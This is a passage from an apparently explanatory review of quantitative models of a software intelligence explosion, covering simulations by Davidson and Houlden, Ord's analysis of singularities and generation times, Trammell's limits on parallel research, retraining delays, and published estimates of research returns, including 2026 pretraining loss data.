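In the simulations, software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. Within four months, it produces at least three years of progress in 41% of runs and at least ten in 12%. Davidson and Houlden round these figures and say that nobody should take more than one significant figure seriously. By their rough comparison, the model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

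They conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today, and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. The last part is an assumption of the model, since no run has more than 16 years of progress available and so none could produce 30 years of progress. In two fifths of the runs, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, which rules out ten years of progress whatever the value of r.

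The authors tried two variants. In one, some of the software gains go into shortening the training runs for new models, and the probabilities barely change. The other begins earlier, with AI that speeds up software progress by only 10%, and builds up to the full speed-up over five years. An earlier start is further from the limits and has better returns, so they raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to 14 years. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year almost doubled, from 17% in a comparison run to 32%. They attribute the increase to the more aggressive inputs and think their overall conclusion still holds, because three years of progress remains probable and ten remains less likely than not.

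Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They warn that uncertainty about the inputs carries directly into the results.

### The same forecast from the formula

The model's central case can be calculated by hand. Software had been doubling every three months, by their estimate, so an eightfold speed-up makes it double about every 11 days, which gives g = 22.2 a year. With c = 0.05, the time formula gives 10.8 months until the infinity.

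The simulation differs from the formula only in lowering r by the same amount with every doubling, from 1.2 at the start to zero at the limit. A year of overall AI progress equals eight doublings of S at the simulation's rates, so the median limit is 88 doublings away. The table compares the formula with the simulation's rule, stepped forward from the median inputs. The last column assumes that software keeps doubling every 11 days.

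| Years of progress gained | Formula, months | Simulation, months | Constant pace, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| unlimited | 10.8 | never | never |

The formula's estimates are within 10% of the simulated time for the first two years of progress and within 20% for the third. After that they are far too short, because r in the simulation falls below 1 after less than two years' worth of progress and the pace then declines.

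After 12 months the simulated path has gained about 4.4 years of progress, consistent with a roughly 60% chance of at least three years and a 20% chance of at least ten. The constant pace gives 4.0 years, which is the initial speed-up of 8 divided by 2, because software accounts for half of progress. Software progress on the simulated path peaks at only about a third faster than on the first day. The feedback loop therefore adds less than half a year to the central forecast, and nearly all the rest comes from the initial speed-up, which is based on surveys and judgement.

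## Ceilings, delays and limited stretches of growth

An explosion condition describes what happens as S goes to infinity, but any real stretch of progress covers a limited range. Near the threshold, whether growth eventually explodes makes very little difference over that range. Suppose two labs both start at g = 5 a year in natural-log units, one with c = +0.01 and the other with c = −0.01. Growth eventually explodes in the first lab and slows forever in the second. Yet the time formula gives 2.6 years to a millionfold gain for the first lab and 3.0 years for the second, and they reach a thousandfold gain only five weeks apart.

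In the exploding lab, S would reach infinity after 20 years. After 10 years it would already have risen by a factor of 10^30, far beyond anything the equation could plausibly describe.

With λ = 1, the two labs have r values of 1.01 and 0.99. Tadepalli's central estimate of λη/β, the ratio in his efficiency condition, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If β is 1 and efficiency is what limits research, c is this ratio minus 1. Starting again from a growth rate of 5, a millionfold gain in his technology level takes 1.8 years at the central estimate, seven weeks at the top of the interval and about 700 years at the bottom. The true value's distance from 1 matters much more than which side of 1 it falls on.

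### When the equations reach infinity

The shared law assumes that c never changes. Ord drops this assumption and lets the rate of progress be any function of the software level, f(S). Adding up the time for each small gain from the starting level S₀, as in the time formula, gives

years to infinity = ∫ dS / f(S), from S₀ to ∞.

If S grows at rate f(S), growth is singular if f(S) stays above zero at every higher S and the integral of 1/f(S) from the current S to infinity is finite. For f(S) = S^(1+c), the integral is finite exactly when c is above zero, which is the familiar condition.

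Growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity in finite time, although the two always occur together under the shared law. For example, if f(S) = S × ln S, the growth rate is ln S, which keeps rising, so growth is superexponential. But each squaring of S takes the same time as the last. If S goes from 10 to 100 in one year, it reaches 10,000 a year later, then 100 million, then 10^16, but it is finite at every date. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.1 is enough to make S reach infinity in finite time, because ln S then follows the shared law with c = 0.1.

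Ord thinks S × ln S could arise if S counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to the logarithm of the population. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids an infinity. Ord concedes that the form is fragile. If rising difficulty turns it into S^0.95 × ln S, the growth rate increases until S reaches about 500 million, then falls.

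The same integral can include a ceiling K. One simple way is to multiply the growth rate in the shared law by (1 − S/K), which shrinks to zero as S approaches K. The growth rate then rises only until S = K × c/(1 + c), which is one eleventh of the ceiling when c = 0.1. If K is a trillion, the ceiling makes practically no difference to the time needed for a millionfold gain. A ceiling can also act much earlier. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls from the first doubling as software gets closer to its limits. The effect of a ceiling therefore depends on how growth slows on the approach as well as on the ceiling's height.

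Ord lists ceilings that could stop growth before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, the information in the available training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. He also warns against assuming that an explosion would end in something like omniscience. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and it could not predict chaotic systems.

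If the speed of progress depends only on S, no time-stepping simulation is needed. Even when the integral of 1/f(S) has no closed form, a computer can evaluate it to any desired accuracy.

### Progress that comes in rounds

In the smooth equations, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a better model helps with research only after someone has designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time one cycle of improvement takes the generation time. It may be seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for improving the main training run, and decades for developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips.

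If f(S) = S² and S starts at 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If S instead stays fixed for each unit and then jumps by S², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. S is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however steep f is, because a finite number of finite jumps cannot add up to infinity.

Rounds also delay finite gains. With g = 5 and c = 0.1, S grows a millionfold in 1.5 years under the smooth formula and becomes infinite after 2. If improvements take effect only at the end of each three-month round, S grows about 3,000-fold in 2 years and a millionfold in 3. When c = 0, rounds of length T reduce the growth rate from g to ln(1 + g × T)/T, or from 5 to 3.2 with three-month rounds. Other values of c require working through the rounds one at a time, which took twelve spreadsheet rows for the c = 0.1 example.

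Infinity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that growth in rounds is singular if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and S grows without limit. Two examples show which requirement does the work:

- If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite. S never reaches infinity at a finite date, even if every round multiplies it by 2^S.
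- If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years. S reaches infinity by then, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to it.

Solomonoff's halving rounds pass this test easily. The shared law with any positive c also passes if each round doubles S, because each round is shorter than the last by a constant factor. But the rounds have to keep shrinking towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model changed too.

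If the generation time has a floor and each round improves S by a fixed proportion, he expects an explosion to pass through several phases:

1. Human research drives ordinary exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds shorten towards machine speed, so growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again at a much faster rate.
4. S approaches a ceiling and levels off.

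With g = 5, c = 0.1 and S doubling in each round, the first doubling takes 49 days and each later one takes 93% as long as the one before. If no round can take less than two weeks, this floor takes effect after 18 doublings, about 1.4 years in, when S has risen 260,000-fold. From then on, S doubles 26 times a year. It reaches a trillionfold gain after 2.3 years, only five months later than without the floor, but it never becomes infinite.

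### What a few years of data can show

Ord concludes that returns observed over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the measure would rise as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and remain finite at every date.

This example always passes the test that Cunningham and colleagues use, which requires the elasticity of progress with respect to S to exceed 1. So does S × ln S, whose elasticity is 1 + 1/ln S, or about 1.07 at S = 1 million. The shared law with c = 0.07 has the same elasticity at that point but, unlike S × ln S, reaches infinity in finite time. A lab that measured 1.07 perfectly at S = 1 million couldn't tell which of the two curves it was on. An elasticity below 1 today could also rise above 1 later.

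This seriously weakens any claim that r > 1 implies a singularity. It has much less effect on the claim that growth is accelerating now, which depends only on the present elasticity. Dates for limited gains can also still be estimated, though less precisely. If c stays between 0 and 0.1 until a millionfold gain, and g is 5, the smooth equation puts that gain between 1.5 and 2.8 years away, whatever happens afterwards. This estimate requires a short generation time, as the quarterly rounds showed.

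Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Tadepalli distinguishes local acceleration from an explosion, which he defines by what happens as technology goes to infinity. In an explosion, each further 1% of technology must keep raising the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. Growth of the form dS/dt = S × ln S does not meet this definition, even though S would eventually outgrow every exponential. Someone deciding how much warning society needs would presumably still count it as an explosion.

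Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall, and thinks governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times. He adds that AI could be dangerous without an explosion. If it made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

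### Infinity on one scale can be ordinary on another

Whether growth accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure that determines the odds of winning, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. Ord points out that a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than superexponential growth does, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too.

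A singularity on an unbounded scale can disappear when the same progress is measured on a bounded one. Suppose an AI fails 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by two percentage points a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at first, then 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and after five months it is infinite. These numbers follow the shared law exactly, with c = 1. Over the same five months, the AI's success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100%, with no singularity.

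Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, has a weakness similar to one in the first mathematical description of a black hole. That description contained an infinity at the black hole's outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable on the kinds of task in the test but could still be poor at learning new things.

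Unlike most measures, S has a scale with a fixed meaning, because it counts research work. An accelerating S is therefore not an artefact of the units. But when modellers have to convert benchmark scores into S, the conversion can turn steady growth into accelerating growth or the reverse.

### Limits on parallel work

Generation time limits how quickly each round can finish, and a related limit applies to how much research can usefully go on at once. In the shared law, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, because doubling their number always multiplies the speed by the same factor. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

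Trammell proposes that effective research effort equals either the raw input of researchers and equipment or the "parallelization technology" that lets people or machines divide, coordinate and combine their work, whichever is smaller. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example of this technology, since it lets one project make good use of more computing power. He sees two obstacles to full parallelization in AI research. First, experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers are only useful if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results.

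To put this into the shared law, suppose the greatest effort that research can absorb grows as S^π, while raw effort on fixed hardware grows as S. The exponent π measures how quickly better AI makes research easier to parallelize. Trammell's three cases then correspond to ranges of π:

- If π is 1 or more, the limit never matters in the long run and the condition is still r > 1.
- If π is below 1 but above 1/r, growth still explodes, but more slowly.
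- If π equals 1/r, automation can raise the growth rate, but growth settles into an ordinary exponential.

When π is below 1, the basic condition becomes π × r > 1, the same form as f × r > 1 for partial automation. If π is below 1/r, growth slows down. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so π must exceed 0.83. At π = 0.9, c falls from 0.1 to 0.04, and if g is 5, the time to infinity rises from 2 years to 5.

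These values of π are only illustrations. Trammell gives no estimate of π and writes that it "has barely been studied". The historical record may not help much, because he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He thinks automating research will still probably produce an explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially about when it would happen.

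The limit might also take a long time to matter. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly, so Trammell expects that the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-off jump in the capacity for parallel work. If this capacity starts at D times the available effort, raw effort catches up when S has grown by a factor of D^(1/(1−π)). With D = 10 and π = 0.5, that takes a 100-fold gain in S. With π = 0.9 it takes a ten-billion-fold gain, and other limits would probably take over first.

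He also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. For example, each AI could become more intelligent, and AI systems would presumably not leave to found competing companies. Developers might also make AI researchers more varied in their thinking than people are, although today's copies share the same biases.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping. That size would indicate D. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how it changes, which is the first step towards estimating π.

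### Retraining and other slow steps

The most obvious lower limit on the generation time is the length of a training run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would hold back progress. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training can shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either can reduce the generation time.

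Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways. The simpler one starts from the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles, which is 1/c in the shared law and about five in the central estimate. With retraining, training runs must also take half as long each time the pace doubles. Developers can achieve this by using one extra doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would double after one software doubling without retraining, retraining raises that to two.

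In the shared law, accounting for retraining adds 1 to 1/c, which changes c to c/(1 + c). A positive c stays positive, so retraining does not alter the explosion condition. But this argument assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum length. If runs start at 100 days and halve after every six doublings of software, they reach 10 days after a millionfold gain in software and one day after a trillionfold gain. Both writers could therefore be right. Retraining could hardly slow the explosion over a very large range of software gains and still rule out a singularity in the end.

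Forethought's other estimate uses a spreadsheet that begins when a developer suddenly automates AI research. Algorithms are then improving about ten times as fast as today, and the latest training run took 100 days. The developer uses half of the computing power to search for better algorithms and the other half to retrain the model continuously. The table gives the months until software reaches infinity. The formula column is 1/(c × g), with g calculated from the spreadsheet's initial doubling time.

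| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Time formula | Spreadsheet, no retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8.7 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Without retraining, the spreadsheet's result is close to that of the time formula. With retraining, the explosion takes 2 to 3.5 times as long, compared with only 20% longer in the simpler estimate. Forethought attributes the gap to different starting points. The simpler estimate assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, while the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives abruptly, when runs are still long. The size of the delay therefore depends mostly on how suddenly automation arrives, which the explosion condition does not include.

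Forethought presents the work as a rough research note. The text describing the spreadsheet gives a 100-fold gain in effective training after 200 days, but the accompanying figures give 13-fold. The model also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, and these could make an explosion faster.

Training data might cause another delay. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* replies that software progress largely means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply. But progress still requires better data, which so far comes mostly from people, and AI beyond human level would have to produce that data itself. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion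 without stopping it. That would hold if the slowdown were one-off, which would lower g without changing the explosion condition. If better data instead became steadily harder to make as S rose, β would be higher, and a large enough increase would push r below 1.

### Which limit comes first

Each of these limits begins to matter at a particular level of S, so a modeller can often tell which comes first without a simulation. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, c is 0.1 and the pace doubles after every ten doublings of software, or every eleven with retraining. Training runs then shorten from 100 days to a 10-day floor after a 10^11-fold gain. A ceiling of 10^12 also ends the acceleration at about 10^11. If research can initially absorb ten times the available effort and π is 0.5, the limit on parallel work comes first, after only a 100-fold gain, and the basic formula is enough until then.

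With π = 0.9, the parallel limit rises to 10^10, close to the other two limits. Their slowing effects on growth would then overlap, and no simple formula covers the overlap. There is also no simple formula when research continues during a training run, because progress then depends on accumulated training as well as current algorithms. These cases need a program that steps through time and tracks when each improvement reached the model doing the research.

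## Turning a condition into a probability

The probability of an explosion is the share of plausible values of r that lie above 1, so the difficult part is deciding which values are plausible. They have to come from data on how fast software has improved and how much research went into it.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

Most estimates of r divide one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

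This ratio equals λ/β only if software has grown at a steady rate. Otherwise it needs a correction. If the growth rate of software is itself rising by a fraction a each year, then

r = growth of software / growth of input + a / (β × growth of input)

The simple ratio is therefore too low when a field is speeding up and too high when it is slowing down. Suppose a field has a true r of 1.5, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Its research input has been growing by 0.43 a year in natural-log units, and that rate suddenly doubles to 0.86. Software growth will eventually double as well, from 0.645 to 1.29 a year, but after two years it is only 0.95. Dividing software growth by input growth at that point gives an r of 1.1.

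The leading AI labs have grown their staff rapidly since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates from recent years could be too low. The size of the error depends on the individual values of λ and β, which can't be determined from the same data.

### The published estimates

Tadepalli lists the main published estimates alongside his own. Eth and Davidson compared software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers to produce the range that Forethought uses. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave separate figures for language models and computer vision.

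| Estimate | Field | Method | Central r | Range | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | Law fitted to data over time | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 12% |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | Growth ratio | none given | 1–4 | all |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Growth ratio, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Growth ratio | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 98% |
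| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Growth ratio | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 79% |
| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | Growth ratio, four measures pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

The last column is a hand calculation. It treats the chess range as a bell curve in r, and the ranges from Ho and Whitfill and from Tadepalli as bell curves in ln r. Davidson and Houlden made every doubling within their range equally likely, so their share is ln 3.6 / ln 9.

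The share above 1 ranges from 12% for chess to all of Eth and Davidson's range. Shah and colleagues read the work of Erdil and colleagues as showing that returns may be high enough for an explosion, but not proving that they are. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call the same evidence imperfect and mixed.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 accounts for experiment chips staying fixed while AI labour grows, but Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 does not. Forethought halves that range to 0.5–2. If the value is equally likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, it has a 50% chance of exceeding 1, which agrees with Forethought's roughly even odds of an explosion.

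### Tadepalli's six inputs

Tadepalli rewrites his efficiency and capability conditions as two ratios that have to exceed 1, which he calls efficiency returns and capability returns. Both have the growth of research staff in the denominator, and calculating them takes six inputs in total.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 a year | 0.42–2.02 |
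| Growth of research staff | 0.86 a year | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | 1.93 a year | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| σ between research tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

The growth rates are in natural-log units, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 0.86 means staff grows 2.4-fold. The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability returns are

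k × 0.46 × 1.93 / ((1 − σ) × 0.86) = 3.45.

The tail index k describes how much research work consists of long tasks. With k = 1.31, doubling the length of tasks AI can complete automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli estimated k from METR's tasks, using only the 15 that took skilled people more than four hours. Lowering that cutoff to one hour gives k = 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Either that change or setting σ to zero lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

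The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four measurements. Inference compute, the computing needed to run a finished model, gets half the weight because it determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. The other three concern training and get a sixth each. Tadepalli's source inferred the fall in inference compute from the prices of open-weight models on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The last two columns of the table come from dividing each measurement by the same staff growth and applying that measurement's margin of error.

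| What fell or improved | Growth a year | r | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1.36 | 74% |
| Training compute for fixed language-model performance | 0.99 | 1.15 | 66% |
| Training compute for a fixed image-recognition score | 0.92 | 1.07 | 55% |
| Language-model algorithms, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0% |
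| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 56% |

Tadepalli calculated the uncertainty of the average from the margins of error within each source, which leaves out the large disagreement between sources. The chance that r exceeds 1 is almost the same if the four measurements are treated as rival answers, because the weighted average of their separate chances is 57%. The weights matter more, since dropping the 0.09 row raises r to 1.26 and the chance that it exceeds 1 to about 70%.

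### The Monte Carlo results, and the same results by hand

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times and checked both conditions on every draw, without simulating any trajectories. The efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws, the capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. In 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition failed.

A table of the normal distribution gives the same shares. The efficiency returns, r, have a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On a normal distribution of ln r, this interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. Since ln(2.52/0.45) is 1.72, one standard deviation is about 0.44. The median r of 1.07 has a logarithm of 0.07, which is 0.15 standard deviations above the threshold at ln 1 = 0, so 56% of the distribution lies above the threshold.

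Even the interval doesn't require the simulation. Tadepalli gives the logarithm of efficiency growth a standard deviation of 0.40, and his range for staff growth implies one of 0.17. Adding the squares and taking the root gives 0.43. The capability returns work the same way. Their median is 2.01 and their interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so the median is about 1.05 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives 85%. (The median is well below the 3.45 from the central values because the central values of k and σ are above the middle of their ranges.)

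Multiplying 56% by 85% gives 47.6%, slightly less than the 49% in the simulation. The two conditions share a denominator, so a draw with slow staff growth raises both returns together. Splitting the draws into halves by staff growth recovers most of the difference:

| Staff growth | Efficiency returns above 1 | Capability returns above 1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower half | 70% | 90% | 63% |
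| Faster half | 42% | 80% | 34% |
| Average | 56% | 85% | 48.5% |

A finer split would bring the total closer to 49%. The correlation can't matter much here, because staff growth accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in either ratio.

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, and he thinks such noisy data can't support a precise probability even if the model is right. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and the possibility of AI choosing research directions better than any person, which could make one more likely.

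He puts more weight on where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw explodes, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

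### One new measurement

Because so much depends on one input, a new estimate of it can change the result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The natural log of 6 is 1.79, and dividing it by the same staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 2.1.

If the uncertainty stays at 0.44, the new median is 1.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so the efficiency condition holds in 95% of cases instead of 56%. Both conditions hold together in about 81% of cases. Tadepalli considers his finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint more robust. Efficiency was tighter in 80% of his draws, but with the new median it is tighter in about 48%, because the medians of the two returns are now almost equal.

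Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They then estimated the effect of training compute from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since Meta had trained models of different sizes with the same methods within each generation. Capability rose by 0.168 points per natural-log unit of compute. Compute explains part of the rise in the best models' scores over time, and Ho and colleagues attribute the other 0.297 points a year to better algorithms. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77 natural-log units a year, so the algorithmic gains were equivalent to increasing training compute about sixfold each year.

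The slope is the weak point, since each generation supplied only four models:

| Generation used for the slope | Efficiency gain a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× | 1.9 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× | 1.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× | 3.5 |

Including the margins of error, the gains range from 1× to 50× a year, and r from 0 to 4.5. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least, but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores, they got a central estimate of 9×, which would put r at about 2.6.

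Training efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that inference efficiency corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce, and that nobody knows how to convert training gains into a number of researchers. Reasoning models set all of this index's records after October 2024, and they score higher partly by using more compute per answer, so a model that needs a sixth of the training compute could still cost more to run.

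The sixfold figure also includes new abilities as efficiency gains. Tadepalli's capability condition already covers new abilities, so using the figure in his efficiency condition counts some progress twice.

### Progress that depends on growing compute

All these estimates come from years when training compute was growing rapidly. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so their measured benefit includes part of the benefit of scaling up. A software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would not get that part.

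In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how the correction would work. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain looks like 3.3-fold. If the company also trains a small model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 operations, and the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. With staff growth of 0.86, r is 1.4 by the first calculation and 1.07 by the second.

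Davidson thinks the real correction is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements, but he doesn't have their data and asks them to publish it. The row for scale-independent gains in Tadepalli's average is at the opposite extreme. It comes from a study of progress between 2012 and 2023, which found a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold and attributed all but a factor of 2.6 to changes that depend on scale. Using that row alone would give an r of 0.1, making an explosion practically impossible.

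An experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) gives a result between these extremes. They combined every year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with every year's public dataset, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. At that budget, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 0.63 a year in natural-log units. Dividing that rate by 0.86 gives an r of about 0.7.

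That figure is only a rough guide. It divides the progress of public methods by the staff growth of leading companies, which also have private methods. The training runs were about a million times smaller than those in Davidson's example, so the experiment misses algorithms that help only at large scale, including any that a company could already use on its existing chips. But unlike most estimates of r, the experiment holds compute fixed, as it would be in an explosion.

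### What the 2026 jump in pretraining can reveal about r

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

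This looks like strong evidence for an explosion, but r is a ratio and the record contains only part of the numerator. If research effort and training compute also grew much faster in 2026, r may not have changed at all. Suppose that efficiency growth doubled from 0.92 to 1.84 a year, and that AI tools doubled the labs' effective research labour over the same year. Dividing by staff growth alone gives an r of 2.1. Counting the AI labour adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the denominator and lowers r to 1.2. (Neither figure is reliable, because growth in such a year is far from steady.)

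The jump is also too sudden to fit well with an r slightly above 1. In the fully automated model, growth is proportional to S^c, so with c = 0.1, software would have to improve about 300-million-fold before its growth rate rose sevenfold. A sevenfold rise within months would therefore have to come from a sudden increase in inputs or from something the law doesn't capture. Effort alone would have had to rise sevenfold with λ = 1, or about 26-fold with λ = 0.6. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates the speed-up from extra AI labour so far at about twofold.

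In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and caught up on unused compute. In that case, some of the progress in 2026 belongs to earlier years. Averaged since GPT-3.5, loss fell about twice as fast as it did before the jump, not seven times as fast. This account fits well with the observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

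Loss also leaves out everything that models learn after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), he also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while barely changing the loss. Loss therefore understates progress between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerates the jump that followed.

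Two indices that combine many capability tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in trend, as Techkoll also reports. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long answers, which loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

Fitting lines with a kink can also show acceleration where there is none. Ho and colleagues tested such a method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it found acceleration 38% of the time on average. Their threshold was only a twofold change, though, so a sevenfold change is much less likely to be chance. Techkoll gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit.

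Davidson nevertheless raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion moderately in November 2026, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He divides the loop into three steps, in which better AI supplies more research labour, labour raises total research effort, and effort improves AI. He thinks recent progress shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. It gives only slight support to the second, because shortages of experiment compute could still appear later. The third step corresponds most closely to r, and the evidence that each unit of effort now produces more progress is weaker if more of the recent speed-up came from AI labour.

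Loss data could help estimate r if companies also published, with each model, the compute that the previous year's algorithms would have needed to reach the same loss, a comparison at constant training compute, and the growth of research effort, including AI labour. The first two would give the numerator of r and the third the denominator.

### Using the estimates in a simulation

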